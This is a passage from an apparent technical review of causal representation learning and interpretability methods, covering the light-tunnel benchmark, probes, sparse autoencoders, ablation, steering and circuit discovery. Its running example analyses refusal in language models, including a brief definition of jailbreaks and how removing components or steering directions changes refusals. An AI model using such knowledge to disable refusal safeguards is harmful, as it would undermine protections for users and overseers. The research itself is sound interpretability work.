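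The cup example shows why interventions help. Suppose someone leaves the cup alone but varies the lamp more widely, raising the variance of Z₁ from 1 to 4. Z₂ is unaffected, but both blends change. U₁ and U₂ now each have variance 2.5, and their covariance has risen from 0 to 1.5. No intervention on U₁ alone or U₂ alone could do that, so the new photographs rule out the blended model. Buchholz and colleagues use this idea to train a network to tell photographs taken after an intervention from ordinary ones. The form of the network's last layer allows only differences that an intervention on a single variable could produce.

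The assumptions about interventions are hard to relax. With fewer interventions than hidden variables, the guarantee fails. If the interventions change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence, the data determine only which variables are upstream of which, not the full graph or the variables themselves. If every intervention changes only the noise in its target, for example by shifting its average, any graph fits the data. This follows from the rival model of A and B, because adding 3 to B's noise has the same effect on the images whether B is a hidden variable that depends on A or the decoder adds A and the noise together.

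The textbook intervention do(Z = z) isn't enough either, because it fixes the variable at one value, and the proof requires it to keep varying at random after the intervention.

### Recovery from several views

A second source of information is a set of simultaneous recordings, called views, that depend on some of the same hidden variables. For example, an X-ray and an MRI scan of one patient both depend on whether a bone is broken, but each also depends on things the other doesn't show.

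Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, train one encoder for each view. The encoders must give matching outputs for the same patient, so each must discard information found only in its own view. Since they could also match by always returning the same number, the training objective rewards outputs that spread out as evenly as possible.

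The theorem assumes that each view is a smooth, invertible function of its own hidden variables, and that the number of shared variables is known. The hidden variables may affect one another in any way, as long as their joint density is smooth and positive almost everywhere. Under these assumptions, the encoders capture everything about the shared variables and nothing about the rest.

This guarantee covers the shared variables only as a block. If two cameras both see the lamp and the cup, U₁ and U₂ satisfy the theorem just as well as Z₁ and Z₂ do, and the theorem doesn't address arrows between them. Adding a view that depends on the lamp but not the cup, such as a light meter, would isolate the brightness, although possibly on a distorted scale.

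A block is enough for some purposes. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes judging a learned representation by whether a causal calculation gives the same answer with it as with the true variables. If brightness and position are confounders in a study, adjusting for U₁ and U₂ gives the same answer as adjusting for Z₁ and Z₂, because each pair determines the other. But someone who wants to know what happens when only the lamp gets brighter needs the variables separately.

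### Recovery from sequences

Observing a system over time can also help, particularly if someone acts on it and keeps a record. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) considers sequences of images with a log that shows which variables someone intervened on at each step, but not the values they set. A robot's record of its own actions might supply such a log.

CITRIS assumes that variables affect one another only from one step to the next, that the rules never change, and that each image determines the hidden variables. The interventions need not be perfect, but no intervention target may be a function of another. Under these assumptions, CITRIS sorts its latent variables into one group for each cause and a leftover group. Because the log records the intervention targets, it is clear which group corresponds to which cause.

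The theorem recovers only the part of each cause that the interventions change. Lippe and colleagues illustrate this with a ball that moves around inside one of two boxes, where an intervention moves the ball to the other box but keeps its position within the box. CITRIS will recover which box the ball is in as the cause, and put its position within the box in the leftover group. Likewise, if people always intervene on two variables together, or never intervene on either, then in some systems no method can separate them. The example is again the rotation of two normal variables.

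### Scoring the results

When researchers know the true variables, they can measure how well a method recovered them, usually with the *mean correlation coefficient*. They pair each true variable with a different learned variable, choosing the pairs that correlate best, and average the strengths of those correlations. A score of 1 means the method recovered the variables perfectly, except possibly for their order and scale.

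Learned variables can score high even when they blend the causes. U₁ and U₂ score 0.71, although each is an equal blend of lamp and cup. If each learned variable were two parts the right variable and one part the wrong one, the score would be 2/√5, or 0.89, and it would rise to 0.99 if the lamp and the cup had a correlation of 0.9. In experiments with artificial encoders, Joshi and colleagues found that correlated causes could raise the score of a blended representation to 0.97.

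Another common score, *R²*, is the share of a true variable's variance that is predictable from the learned variables. Predicting brightness from U₁ and U₂ together gives a perfect R² of 1. A high score therefore shows that the learned variables retain the information, but not that they keep the true variables separate, unless researchers predict each true variable from a single learned variable or group. Joshi and colleagues tested the standard scores under several common conditions and concluded that none is reliable in all of them. They note that this also matters for research on the features inside trained networks, where researchers use sparse autoencoders for much the same task.

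Researchers score a graph by counting its missing and extra arrows. A reversed arrow counts as two errors, one missing and one extra.

By these measures, the methods did well in their developers' own simulations. Buchholz and colleagues generated images of coloured balls whose coordinates affected one another. With two, five and ten balls, their method's mean correlation was 0.87, 0.94 and 0.89, compared with 0.19 to 0.31 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. Its graphs had an average of 1.4, 2.0 and 11.0 errors. Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on rendered videos of a teapot whose position, rotation and lighting changed. The average R² between each group of latent variables and its corresponding cause was 0.96.

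These simulations largely satisfied the theorems' assumptions, but that doesn't guarantee success. Such theorems prove that only the right answer fits the data perfectly, but they don't establish that training will find it or how much data training needs. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) notes that much of the field's theory concerns the limit of infinite data. In one of Buchholz and colleagues' tests, the interventions were perfect but did not shift the average of any variable's noise. Their theorem covers this case, but the version of their method with a nonlinear encoder had a mean correlation of only 0.05. They explain that without such shifts, training often fails to find the best solution.

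### The light tunnel

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested the same three methods on a physical device called a light tunnel. It is a long chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotatable polarising filters between them. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. Sensors measure light, electric current and the angle of each filter.

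The five inputs are the causes that a method should recover, and the researchers know their values because they set them. The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lamp until the camera saturates. The filters dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. That factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues trained a network on images labelled with the input values, and it could read all five inputs from new images, so the images contain the information needed to recover them.

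They also built a noiseless substitute for the tunnel. A small neural network, trained on separate data, generates the image for any setting of the five inputs, and formulas give the sensor readings. Running each method on both versions shows whether a failure is due to something in the real recordings or also occurs with the substitute.

The test of the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues used inputs drawn from a linear causal model with normal noise. The data included 10,000 images without interventions and, for each input, 10,000 with an intervention on that input. The method was run five times from different random starting points. On the synthetic images, the mean correlation was 0.891 and the graph had 2.0 errors. On the real images, the mean correlation fell to 0.285, the number of errors rose to 7.6, and the graphs were very different from one run to the next.

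The graph scores are better than the method would get in a real application. The researchers followed the original paper in keeping exactly as many arrows as the true graph has, a number nobody would know in practice. Each missing arrow is therefore matched by an extra one, so 2.0 errors means one wrong arrow and 7.6 means nearly four.

Both versions used the same inputs, so the difference must come from how the images were produced. Gamella and colleagues attribute it to noise. The tunnel's lamp flickers, its sensors are imprecise, and the filter angles change how much both matter. Buchholz and colleagues say their theory extends to noise that is added to the data, but the tunnel's noise is more complicated. The noise explanation is plausible, and an experiment could test it by gradually adding noise to the synthetic images and recording when the scores collapse.

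The graph scores are harder to interpret because the interventions may not have been perfect. Gamella and colleagues say that their interventions shifted the average of the target, but not that they also removed the effects of its causes, as a perfect intervention would. If those effects remained, the theorem did not guarantee the right graph, even on the synthetic images. Imperfect interventions can't explain why the real images gave worse results, though, since the interventions were the same for both.

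The multiview method gave a mixed result. Its four views were the camera image, a set of light and current readings that depend only on the lamp, and the readings from two angle sensors. The method consistently recovered the three colours from the image and the lamp readings, even though different colour settings can give similar lamp readings, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. But it failed to recover either angle from the image and the matching angle sensor, although that sensor reports the angle almost directly. The image encoder did not learn the angle, though the sensor encoder did. The results on synthetic data were no better.

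CITRIS failed on both the real and the synthetic data. Gamella and colleagues gave it a sequence of 100,000 steps with a record of every intervention target. The average R² between each group of latent variables and its proper cause was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on synthetic data. The largest R² with a wrong cause was much higher, at 0.620 and 0.636, so some information about the inputs ended up in the wrong groups. Gamella and colleagues could not explain the failure.

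| Method | In its makers' simulations | Synthetic tunnel | Real tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (mean correlation) | 0.87 to 0.94 on pictures of balls | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Multiview | Not scored on the same tasks | Colours recovered, angles not | Colours recovered, angles not |
| CITRIS (R² with the proper cause) | 0.96 on videos of a teapot | 0.120 | 0.092 |

### How much the failures show

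To test the methods fairly, Gamella and colleagues used the original code where they could, reproduced the original simulations, searched over training settings and consulted the makers of the contrastive and multiview methods. They still can't rule out that another network architecture or more data would have made the multiview method or CITRIS succeed. Both did just as badly on noiseless data, so the messiness of real-world data alone doesn't explain either failure.

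The tunnel tests only part of what these methods assume. Researchers chose the causal relationships among the five inputs and programmed them into the computer, which guaranteed that the relationships had the form each method needs. The mixing function was the only part they did not control. The tunnel cannot show whether, for example, real causes follow a linear model with normal noise.

Gamella and colleagues also stress that only failure is informative. A method that can't handle a lamp and two filters is unlikely to cope with a street scene, but one that can might still fail there.

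After discussions with Francesco Locatello, who helped develop the multiview method, and others, Gamella and colleagues softened some of their wording. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they wrote that all the methods "fail to recover" the causes, on a system where the methods should work. The revised abstract says that the methods fail to consistently recover them, which better fits the multiview method's success with the colours. The revision also clarifies that different inputs always produce different images, and corrects a statement about the R² score. The scores in the table did not depend on that wording.

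Later in 2025, Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced a larger benchmark, *CausalVerse*, though its scenes are simulated. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, falling and colliding objects, robots and traffic. They deliberately did not tailor the scenes to any method. On three kinds of still image, a network trained with the right answers had a mean correlation of 0.99. The best of four causal methods averaged 0.58, and the worst 0.26. Five methods for video scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

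Some of those methods kept the information but failed to separate it. One contrastive method had a mean correlation of 0.43 but an R² of 0.97, much like the blends of lamp and cup. Its theory guarantees only that it recovers the variables as a block, so it did well by that standard.

Chen and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If n variables change between environments, the best method needs data from at least 2n + 1 environments, but the scenes supplied only four. When the researchers rendered one scene again with enough environments, the method's mean correlation clearly improved. When they gave it wrong labels for the environments, its predictions of the true variables became far worse than guessing the average. These results are reassuring about the theorem but less so about applications, because outside a simulation nobody can count the hidden variables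 to check whether there are enough environments.

Newer methods continue to do well in simulations closer to their own assumptions. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method for hidden variables that take only a few values. From 10,000 rendered images, the method recovered the exact graph of a small mechanical scene in which two balls on a tray affect a ball on a seesaw, which affects whether another ball is visible. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) used CausalVerse for its tests and explains that most of the field relies on simulation because labels for the true causes of real data are hard to obtain.

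### Real data without known causes

The strongest claims in the field are therefore theorems, and a bad score on the tunnel doesn't refute them, because the tunnel may violate their assumptions. The high recovery scores come from simulations, many of which the methods' developers designed to meet the methods' assumptions. The tunnel is an independent test on physical data, and of the three methods tested on it, only the multiview method recovered any of the causes reliably.

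Biologists would like to use these methods on cells, where they can intervene by switching off individual genes and then measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. However, *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that most of the theorems assume an intervention on every hidden variable, which real experiments on cells rarely provide. Switching off one gene might also disturb several hidden processes at once. The paper instead aims only to separate whatever responds to the interventions from whatever stays the same.

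*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) keeps the more ambitious aim of recovering the hidden processes in cells as they change over time. It proves that its method, CITE-VAE, can do this under its assumptions. It also reports that, in tests on real cells, CITE-VAE predicts the effects of unseen interventions better than earlier methods.

These predictions could have failed, and their success is useful to someone choosing which gene to target. But it doesn't show that the latent variables are the cell's real processes. As with the cup, we could scramble the latent variables and have the decoder unscramble them, and also describe each intervention in the scrambled variables. This second model would predict exactly the same gene activity for every intervention, seen or unseen. The proof rules it out only if the proof's assumptions hold in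 cells, and the predictions don't test whether they do.

To test the recovered variables, researchers would need evidence from outside the model. If a latent variable supposedly tracks the cell cycle, for instance, they could photograph the same kind of cells under a microscope, determine each cell's stage, and check whether the variable matches it. They could then halt the cycle with a drug and check whether this variable changes first and only the variables downstream of it change afterward.

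## What do probes, ablations and steering show about a component's role?

Interpretability researchers, like biologists studying a cell, have thousands of measurements and no labels for what any of them means. But they can change any of the numbers directly, which biologists can't do.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the lists by adding to their numbers. Inside a layer, *attention heads* move information from one token's list to another's, and a *feed-forward network* processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Most of the methods in this section read or change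 activations, though researchers can also change the prompt or the trained weights.

### Refusal on the three rungs

In their position paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi and colleagues apply the causal ladder to a model that refuses some requests. On the first rung, researchers test whether a layer's activations predict refusal. If they do, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute refusal, and later layers may not use the information.

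On the second rung, researchers replace the layer's activations and measure how often the model refuses. If the rate changes, the intervention affects refusal on the tested prompts. Other layers may matter just as much, and the effect may disappear with a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

The third rung concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak gets a model to answer a harmful request, researchers might ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse that prompt. Finding one tells them something about that run, but not yet about other prompts.

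The common methods all leave a similar gap between what researchers measure and what they often write.

| Method | What researchers do | What they estimate | What this supports | What they often write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier on a layer's activations | How well the layer predicts refusal | "Refusal can be decoded here" | "The model represents refusal here" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learn a dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation from a few entries | A sparse description that rebuilds activations well | "This entry is active on refusals" | "This is the model's refusal feature" |
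| Ablation | Remove a component's contribution | The change in refusals under that kind of removal | "Setting this head to zero reduced refusals on these prompts" | "This head computes refusal" |
| Activation patching | Copy a state from one prompt's run into another's | The change in refusals after the copy | "Copying this state makes the model refuse these prompts" | "This is the refusal mechanism" |
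| Steering | Add a direction to the activations | Refusals at each strength | "Adding this direction increases refusals on these prompts" | "The model's refusal variable lies along this direction" |

### Is necessity a counterfactual claim?

A component is necessary for a refusal if the model would not have refused that prompt without it. Joshi and colleagues place this claim on the third rung, with other counterfactual claims, which they describe as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They are right about medical patients, but their description is much less convincing for a network, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the component removed.

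Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual as the output under a different intervention with all other external factors held fixed. For a language model, those factors are the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to pick the next token. Together these factors determine the output, and researchers control all of them. Whether a component was necessary for a particular refusal is still a third-rung (counterfactual) question by definition, but researchers can answer it directly by running the model again with only that component changed.

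The distinction between the rungs does matter when researchers report only averages, which can hide individual effects, as in the coin-flip example. If removing a head turns 10 refusals into answers and 10 answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same, but comparing each prompt's outputs with and without the head would reveal the head's role.

Researchers who rerun a model with a component removed face two difficulties. They have to decide what "removed" means, and different choices can give different answers. If they want to ask about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it hadn't recognised the request as dangerous, they also need to know which activations amount to recognising danger. Joshi and colleagues' list of open questions includes when activation patching gives the counterfactual answer.

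### Probes

To build a linear probe for refusal, researchers run the model on labelled prompts, record a layer's activations h, and fit a weighted sum w·h + b that is high for refusals and low for other responses. They then test it on new prompts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers looked for properties such as sentence length and syntactic category in the activations of language networks.

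A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a *control task*, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

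Even a probe that passes this check may read information that the model doesn't use. A probe on a layer that records vocabulary could predict refusal because harmful requests contain more words like "explosive", whether or not those words affect the decision. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how the model's performance changed. If w has length 1, the simplest way to remove it is to replace h with h − (w·h)w, which leaves nothing for that probe to read.

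Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran such a test in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task whose requirements they knew. They trained small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also read how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure.

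Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, although the probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect either. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random link reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

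This is strong evidence that the models rely on the link, but weaker evidence that they never use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation, they found that information about depth and distance helps determine where attention goes. A null result from removing information in one place therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses it elsewhere.

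Probe accuracy can also fail to show where a model uses information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to the whole state reached its maximum accuracy in every layer of Chameleon-7B, but the intervention had its largest effect in layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activations for the objects, but changing those activations had no effect. Changing them in the middle layers did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there. A component with low probe accuracy may therefore still affect the model's answer.

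### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs a concept to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. In its basic form, it minimises

‖x − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here x is the activation, the d's are the learned directions, and the z's are their strengths, which are never negative. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry is called a latent. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the text that activates it most, or have a language model write a description and test how well the description predicts when the latent is active.

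SAEs are based on the idea that a network stores more concepts than a layer has numbers, with only a few active at a time. Even if that is true, the wrong description can score better on the training objective. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and a larger one might have nine, one for each combination.

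Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a blue square with both entries, each at strength 1, adds 2 to the second term. A single "blue square" entry of length 1 gives the same perfect reconstruction at strength √2, which adds only about 1.41. Minimising the objective therefore favours the combined entry, even though the network in this example handles colour and shape separately.

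Leask and colleagues found that a GPT-2 latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. They also found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary half that size. Dictionary size therefore partly determines which "features" researchers find.

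The latents a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each on the same part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The most stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents contributed less and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. They also fell within regions of activation space that reappeared across runs,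 much as the blends of lamp and cup in the previous section contained the same information as the original variables.

This makes the instability less worrying, but a stable latent may still not be a unit the model uses. Every run has the same objective, so they might all learn "blue square".

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well on the usual metrics as descriptions of latents from trained models. A good score can therefore reflect patterns in the text that pass through any network, even one that has learned nothing.

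Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents from random networks tended to respond to a single token, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in chess models. The lesson is to compare SAEs with a random network and measure how abstract their latents are.

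Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. In their main comparison, they kept each dictionary direction close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a single latent had to identify a concept, they scored 0.69, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

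"Close to random" overstates how tightly the SAE was restricted. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted SAE could still learn a lot. Freezing the directions completely reduced performance more. With one type of SAE, the share of variance reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Yet in another test, a single latent with a completely random direction identified concepts as well as a trained one. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

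Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs themselves.

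A latent can be useful in an experiment even if it isn't a natural unit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to decompose a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual questions. They ranked the latents by how closely each latent aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared on both lists.

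Removing 54 latents that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer changed 27% of the answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The shared latents had a larger effect partly because Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them for their influence on the answer. When they chose latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: removing the shared latents changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only latents changed 8.5%. The probe-only latents therefore had a weaker effect than the shared ones, but still a clear one.

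In a test with 16 shared latents, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The model did not become more accurate. These latents push the model towards saying "True", which is a narrower role than representing truth.

### Three ways to remove a component

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with zero, its average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt (*resampling*). The choice of replacement can matter a lot.

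Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and a model refuses whenever the outputs of two components, H and C, add up to more than 5. H outputs 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. C outputs 4 on every prompt. The total is 8 on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones, so the model refuses exactly the harmful ones.

| Replacement | Replacing H: refusals on harmful / harmless prompts | Replacing C: refusals on harmful / harmless prompts |
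|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Zero | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Average | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| Resampled | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |

Only H carries information about harm. Zero ablation makes H and C look equally important, because the rest of the model relies on C's constant output. Replacing H's output with its average of 2 gives a total of 6, so the model refuses every prompt. A researcher who tested only harmful prompts would see no change and might conclude that H plays no role.

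Resampling uses only values that the component produces, but half of the replacements for H come from other harmful prompts and change nothing. Each result is correct for its own kind of replacement. The claim "Removing H reduces refusals" is therefore incomplete until the researcher states what replaced H and which prompts were tested.

The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A common score is the fraction of the damage from ablating a layer that the model avoids when it gets the SAE's reconstruction instead. For the smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues list, the score is 0.915 with zero ablation and 0.876 with mean ablation. The SAE is the same in both cases, but zero ablation does more damage, so the reconstruction looks better by comparison.

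### Self-repair

An ablation can also fail to reveal a component's role because other components make up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues call this self-repair the "hydra effect" in a 2023 paper that Joshi and colleagues cite.

Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 2. Head A normally adds 3 to the score, and head B adds nothing while A is active but adds 2.5 if A is removed. Removing A therefore lowers the score only from 3 to 2.5, so the model still refuses and A seems to contribute little. But if researchers remove A and also hold B at its original value of 0, the score falls to 0 and the model complies.

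The first experiment estimates A's *total effect*, which includes B's response and is 0.5 here. The second estimates its *direct effect*, which is 3. A researcher needs to know the total effect to disable refusal, and the direct effect to understand what normally produces it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists as one assumption of activation patching that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. In self-repair, an intervention does activate such circuits.

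### Sufficiency and necessity

A component is *sufficient* for refusal on a harmless prompt if copying its state from a harmful prompt makes the model refuse. It is *necessary* on a harmful prompt if removing its contribution makes the model comply. The same component can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose detectors A and B are both on for harmful prompts and off for harmless ones. In one model, either detector alone triggers a refusal (an OR rule). In another, refusal requires both (an AND rule).

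| Experiment | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on A for a harmless prompt | Refuses | Complies |
| Turn off A for a harmful prompt | Refuses | Complies |
| Turn on both for a harmless prompt | Refuses | Refuses |
| Turn off both for a harmful prompt | Complies | Complies |

Adding A reveals its role only in the OR model, and removing A reveals it only in the AND model, so a researcher who runs only one kind of test will systematically miss one kind of component. Removing components in groups would find the two detectors in the OR model, but with 100 attention heads there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to try. An OR rule is also one reason a behaviour can have several circuits.

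Joshi and colleagues write that patching identifies only something sufficient to produce the behaviour. That is true of patching from harmful prompts into harmless ones, but patching in the other direction tests necessity, and they recommend testing both. Sharma and colleagues ran similar tests on their bracket models. Blocking the attention link showed that it was necessary. They then ran the models on corrupted input and restored the correct activations one stage at a time. Restoring them before the second layer's attention step almost never recovered the right answer, while restoring them just after it always did.

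Necessity can also vary between prompts. If 30% of harmful prompts activate only detector A, then removing A from the OR model stops it from refusing those prompts and has no effect on the rest. A is then necessary for refusal on 30% of the harmful prompts, but an average refusal rate of 70% doesn't show which ones.

### Steering

To steer a model towards refusal, researchers can take the average activation on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and add the resulting direction v to the activations while the model runs:

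h := h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If refusals become more common as α rises, v is what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". It is a stronger claim that v is the variable the model itself uses to determine whether it refuses.

Steering can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't itself use. Suppose the first number in an activation determines refusal and the second determines how formal the response is. The model's own refusal direction is then (1, 0). If the harmful prompts in the researchers' sample happen to be more formal than the harmless ones, their steering direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of it raises the refusal number by 0.6, so steering works, but it also raises formality by 0.8. The direction (0.6, −0.8) would raise the refusal number by the same amount while making the response less formal. The cosine similarity of these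 two steering directions is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they point slightly away from each other. Successful steering can't show which of them the model uses, if either. Patching a learned subspace can mislead in a related way.

Steering is also unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which the same direction had a strong effect on some prompts, none on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on still others. This happened even with prompts like those used to find the direction. Small changes in wording often weakened the effect. If v were the model's own variable for the behaviour, we would expect steering with it to work more consistently. The effect could still vary, though, because some prompts are much further than others from the point at which the model's response changes.

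The side effects of steering depend on its strength. In one set of experiments in the review, moderate steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points, while strong steering made the model's writing noticeably worse. Measuring only the refusal rate would miss both effects. An incoherent response to a harmful request might count as a refusal if responses are scored only on whether they give harmful help.

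More precise edits don't prove that researchers have found the model's own variables either. Korznikov and colleagues used a test in which changing a few SAE latents should make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score rewards changing the intended fact and leaving others alone. Trained SAEs scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and SAEs with random dictionary directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions helped, but much of the control was possible without it. For both kinds of SAE, the researchers also trained a mask to choose which latents to change, so some of the success came from that search.

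Further experiments could distinguish a direction the model uses to decide whether to refuse from one that only changes refusals when steered. If the model uses v this way, the amount of v on ordinary prompts should predict whether it refuses. Removing v on harmful prompts should stop refusals, and setting v to a level that occurs naturally on harmful prompts should cause them. Neither change should affect formality. The direction (0.6, 0.8) would fail this last test because adding it changes formality as well as increasing refusals.

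## Is the circuit that was found the only one?

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. The usual tests check whether a candidate circuit works, and many different candidates can pass them. Researchers still often refer to "the circuit" for a task, which suggests that a network has only one.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

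In a common test task, a language model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find a circuit for this task, researchers represent the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward networks, and an edge means that one component's output is part of a later component's input. For GPT-2 small, an old language model with 144 attention heads, the graph has about 32,500 edges.

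A method called ACDC then prunes the graph. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the answer. It then goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's original signal with the one from the corrupted run. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC discards the edge. Other methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, or use optimisation to learn which edges to keep.

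Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, score the resulting circuits in four standard ways:

- *Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when all other edges carry corrupted signals.
- *Sufficiency* is the circuit's accuracy on the task under the same conditions.
- *Necessity* is the accuracy that remains when the circuit's own edges carry corrupted signals and the others don't. A low number is good.
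- *Minimality* is the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

These scores depend on which edges researchers keep when they test a circuit. In many studies, they keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search had discarded. In one comparison by Makou and colleagues, keeping the discarded edges raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

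A circuit can get perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity without being the only one that does. Suppose that in the OR model from the previous section, where detector A or B alone triggers a refusal, both detectors act through the same output head C. The circuit of A and C is sufficient because it produces the refusals by itself. It is also necessary, because removing it stops all refusals, since B can't act without C. The circuit of B and C is just as small and gets the same scores.

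*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate. A network with ten separate two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits with perfect faithfulness.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of the two inputs is on. They found more than one answer to each of four questions:

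- Which circuit computes XOR? They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them gave perfect answers.
- What does a given circuit compute along the way? They looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron that fitted its activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average.
- Which algorithm does the network follow? They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tested whether swapping internal states had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly.
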